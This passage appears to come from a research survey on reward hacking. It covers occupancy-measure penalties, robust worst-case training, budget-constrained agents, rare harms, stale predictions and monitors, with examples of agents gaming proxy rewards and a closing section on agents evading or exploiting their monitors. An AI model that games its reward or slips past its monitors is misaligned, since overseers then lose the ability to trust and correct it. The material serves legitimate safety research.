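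*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy reward is the one the designer wrote, and the true reward is the one she cares about. The definition requires the two to correlate across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

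In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward falls as total commuting time rises. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the agent was in situations where there was no reason to expect the proxy to match the true reward.

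A common safeguard in training language models is to penalize an agent for choosing different actions from a reference policy, but small differences can add up. Suppose a robot in a safe room has a 1% chance per step of leaving for a room from which it can't return, and a new policy raises this to 2%. The two policies are almost the same on any single step, but at γ = 0.99 the share of discounted time in the bad room rises from 50% to 66%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that a very broad class of penalties on action choices can't be guaranteed to prevent reward hacking, however the designer scales them. In their blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

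They therefore compare occupancy measures, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Here μ is the new policy's share of discounted time in a state or state-action pair, and μ_ref is the reference policy's. If the delivery robot's policy is the reference and the new policy chooses its door at random, each room's share changes by 0.324. The depot contributes 0.324² / 0.729 = 0.144 and the side room contributes 0.324² / 0.081 = 1.296, for a total of 1.44. The same change counts nine times as much in the side room because the reference policy spends one ninth as much discounted time there. Language-model training usually uses the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the shares, so it penalizes visits to states that the reference policy rarely enters less heavily.

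If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Suppose the proxy gives one point per step in the side room and r is 0.6. Choosing doors at random raises the proxy reward by 1.19 standard deviations, and the penalty is √(0.64 × 1.44) = 0.96, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If the proxy gain were below 0.96, the formula would not guarantee any improvement. The formula also holds only if the agent never does anything the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments no policy can bring the bound above zero, even though better policies exist.

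To estimate the divergence, the method collects runs from both policies in each round of training and trains a discriminator, a network that predicts which policy a state and action came from. A well-trained discriminator's output gives the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The method lowers the agent's reward where this ratio is high and then trains the policy in the usual way. It doesn't learn a successor representation (SR), so its results support comparing occupancy measures but don't show that a learned SR would be accurate enough for that comparison.

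The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The pandemic agent sets lockdown levels, and its proxy reward leaves out political downsides. The tomato agent can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
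| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference policy in all four environments. The penalty on states and actions beat the penalty on actions alone in every environment. It closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward for blood glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. Comparing states alone barely helped in traffic, which is a concern for anyone planning to use an ordinary SR, since it counts states and not actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the divergence as a means of prevention and did not measure how often an alarm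 based on it would be right.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a larger one the true reward. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the run ends there. The occupancy measure is therefore how often each pair of prompt and response occurs, so comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing action choices. The reference policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty 9.16, training with the KL penalty 16.81, and training with the χ² penalty 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), and the experiment does not test predictions of future states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparing occupancy measures to give different results from comparing action choices for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they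 did not test such agents.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They find the one on which the policy would do worst and train the policy to do as well as possible on it. If p is the gain in proxy reward, the worst-case gain in true reward is

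r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

For the robot that chooses its door at random, this guarantees a gain of 0.57 standard deviations instead of 0.38. The formula penalizes only the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy gain doesn't account for.

They compared the two methods in the same kinds of environment. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations and leave out states that the reference policy never visits:

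| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: Laidlaw | True reward: Liu | Worst case: Laidlaw | Worst case: Liu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

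The robust method did far better in most environments on the worst case, which it trains for. On the true reward, it did better in two environments and worse in three. The worst case matters only if someone could plausibly want the reward that produces it. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a version limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as with successor features. The worst-case weights can help a designer find the weak point of her proxy. For the robust policy in traffic, nearly all the weight was on the gap between cars.

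The designer has to choose r without knowing its true value. Only 0.3 and 0.4, of the values from 0.1 to 0.8, gave a higher true reward than the reference policy in traffic. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 using the worst-case scores, without looking at the true reward. They point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty weight by its true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

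A penalty for leaving the reference policy also discourages good new behaviour. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe this as a tension between suppressing reward hacking and permitting legitimate improvement. Their alternative needs no reference policy. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and scores both with its current estimate of reward. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated movement tasks, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. But the method needs initial data without any reward hacking, which the researchers got for the gridworlds by removing the opportunity to hack.

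### Keeping an agent within a budget

An agent can also use successor features to enforce a limit on cost directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) presents SafeDSR, a method in which the agent learns one set of successor features and two sets of weights. The first set of weights turns the features into expected reward Q, and the second turns them into expected cost K. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q − λK. After each episode, λ rises if the cost was over budget and falls if it was under.

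They tested this in a small world of connected rooms, where each step in a marked area costs one point and the budget is five. The table shows how many times the agent reached the goal within budget during 500,000 steps, averaged over the middle half of ten runs:

| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| Ordinary Q-network with the same rule for λ | 8,164 | 98 | 0.2 |
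| Best of eleven other methods | 6,899 | 9 | 0 |

The comparison with the Q-network is the most informative because both agents explored in the same way. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR but ran the eleven other methods with default settings. In three rooms, about half of SafeDSR's training episodes that reached the goal went over the safety budget.

When Girstl and colleagues changed the marked area from a diamond to a square, retraining only the reward and cost weights was enough to redirect the agent. When they swapped the free and costly areas, the agent still found a way through, but a change this large can require relearning the successor features. The swap also exposes a weakness of constraints, since an agent that has always avoided an area has learned little about it. Pretraining the features on random observations generally helped. They judged these tests mainly by the paths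 the agents took.

The budget limits the average damage per run, so an agent that causes 5,000 points of damage on one run in a thousand, and none on the others, stays within a budget of five points.

### Rare and distant harms

Suppose an agent has one chance in a thousand of entering, at step 200, a state that it can never leave. The discount weights from step 200 onwards make up γ²⁰⁰ of the total, so the state's share of discounted time is 0.001 × γ²⁰⁰:

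| γ | Share of discounted time |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.7 in a trillion |
| 0.99 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 8.2 in 10,000 |

If the agent does the damage in one step and moves on, the share is even smaller, at 1.3 in a million when γ = 0.99.

Prediction errors are usually much larger than the one-in-a-thousand probability of this harm. In the taxi experiment with fuel, the mean squared error for event probabilities was below 0.001, which allows a typical error of about 0.03, thirty times the probability of the harm. The worst errors were larger. Even an overseer with a perfect simulator would need about 100,000 runs to estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance to within 10% of its true value.

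Liu and colleagues found the problem at about this scale in the traffic environment. The policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method spent 3.8 parts in 10,000 of its discounted time on states and actions that, according to the discriminator, the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer cut this to 1.8, and the robust method cut it to zero. In the pandemic and blood-glucose environments, the discriminator found no such states for any policy. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events, so a reading of zero does not rule them out. Their bound on the discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. The proof also assumes that the ratio between the two occupancy measures is bounded, so it does not cover states that the reference policy never visits.

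When a harm is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. Suppose an overseer monitors 100,000 runs, of which 100 will end in the irreversible state. A monitor that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives her 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. With the error rates that Dhodapkar and Pishori measured for their office agent, only about one alarm in 125 would be real. More than half of their runs contained a violation, though, so their rates may not carry over to rare harms. This arithmetic assumes that something distinguishes the dangerous runs in advance. If the harm is pure chance, every run carries the same risk, and she has no basis for stopping some runs and not others.

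Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the share six times larger because a longer horizon gives more weight to distant states. It doesn't make a rare state more likely, though, so no discount factor can bring the share above one in a thousand. Long-range predictions are also harder to learn.

A separate predictor works better for a known danger. The engineer can train a general value function that counts 1 when the agent first enters the state, without discounting during the run. This predicts the probability of 0.001 directly, and she can give it its own threshold. She can also train it on extra examples of the danger if she corrects for having added them. Girstl and colleagues oversample rare rewards and costs when training their features and weights, but not their successor features. This helps the agent recognize a costly state, but doesn't help it estimate how often it will get there. A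 separate predictor, however, covers only harms that somebody has named, so it would miss the open fire door.

The distributional successor measure that Wiltzer and colleagues introduced represents different kinds of run separately. In the example, 999 runs in a thousand spend no time in the irreversible state, and one spends 13% of its discounted time there at γ = 0.99. The ordinary average of 0.013% doesn't show how bad that one run is. But the practical version of the measure uses equally weighted models, so it would need about a thousand of them to give this run its own. The measure also still needs a long horizon, because at γ = 0.9 even the bad run spends less than a billionth of its discounted time in the irreversible state.

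### When the prediction is out of date

A monitor that reads stored predictions is out of date whenever those predictions are. In the pallet example, it would report that the robot was on its way to the depot. Adding the corridor to the forbidden list would not help, because the stored row predicts only a brief visit there. SafeDSR has the same limitation, because its successor features have to be relearned if a route closes.

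The reference can go out of date too. Laidlaw and colleagues collect new runs from both policies in every round, so their comparison stays current during training. After release, somebody would have to keep running the reference policy in the changed environment. Otherwise, when a road closes, the comparison could flag drivers as reward hacking for taking a sensible detour.

An overseer can look for outdated predictions by comparing them with what happens. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes backward-looking value functions, which can estimate how much battery a small drone should have used by the time it reaches a given place. In simulation, the drone flew normally for 10,000 steps. The researchers then made its engine waste power or changed how it chose its moves, and the reported probability of an anomaly became high.

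Such an alarm detects change, whether or not the change is dangerous. A new door that shortens the robot's route would set it off. The alarm is also a poor way to notice that a rare harm has become more likely. If the risk rises from one in a thousand runs to one in a hundred, the overseer will have no direct evidence of the increase until the harm occurs, which will take a hundred runs on average.

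### Training an agent against its monitor

If a monitor's output affects the reward, the agent can improve its score by avoiding bad states or by reaching them in ways that the monitor misses. Laidlaw and colleagues use a discriminator as this kind of monitor and keep retraining it as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues found that with too little retraining, the agent still visited states that the reference policy never visits. They did not test whether the agent was exploiting particular errors in the discriminator or whether the penalty was too weak.

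The monitor's errors can cause trouble even without such training. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, each with a true risk of 1%, and the monitor's estimates are right on average but typically off by half a percentage point. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.2%, which understates the true risk by a factor of four or five. Training gives the agent many more chances to find such errors.

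The risk is probably greater if the monitor reads features that the agent is still learning, because training could change them until the predicted risk falls. Girstl and colleagues freeze their features after 50,000 steps to make training more stable, which should also prevent this. None of these works tested whether an agent's features would change in this way.

Work on language models faces the same choice about where to use a monitor, although it doesn't predict states. *IR³* (2026) proposes training with a ceiling on estimated reward hacking and a penalty that grows whenever the estimate exceeds it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instead intervenes after training, using probes to detect reward hacking in the model's activity and steering the model only when the reading passes a threshold. This reduced reward hacking, but the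 model had not been trained against the probes, and the paper leaves tests on models trained to evade them for future work.

An engineer could train against one monitor and keep a second out of training. The second monitor still becomes less useful if she uses it to choose which agents to keep. Suppose 10% of her candidate agents are dangerous, and the second monitor catches 80% of those without any false alarms. If she discards every agent it flags, about 2% of the remaining agents are dangerous. That is a large improvement, but running the same monitor again won't catch any of the dangerous agents that remain.
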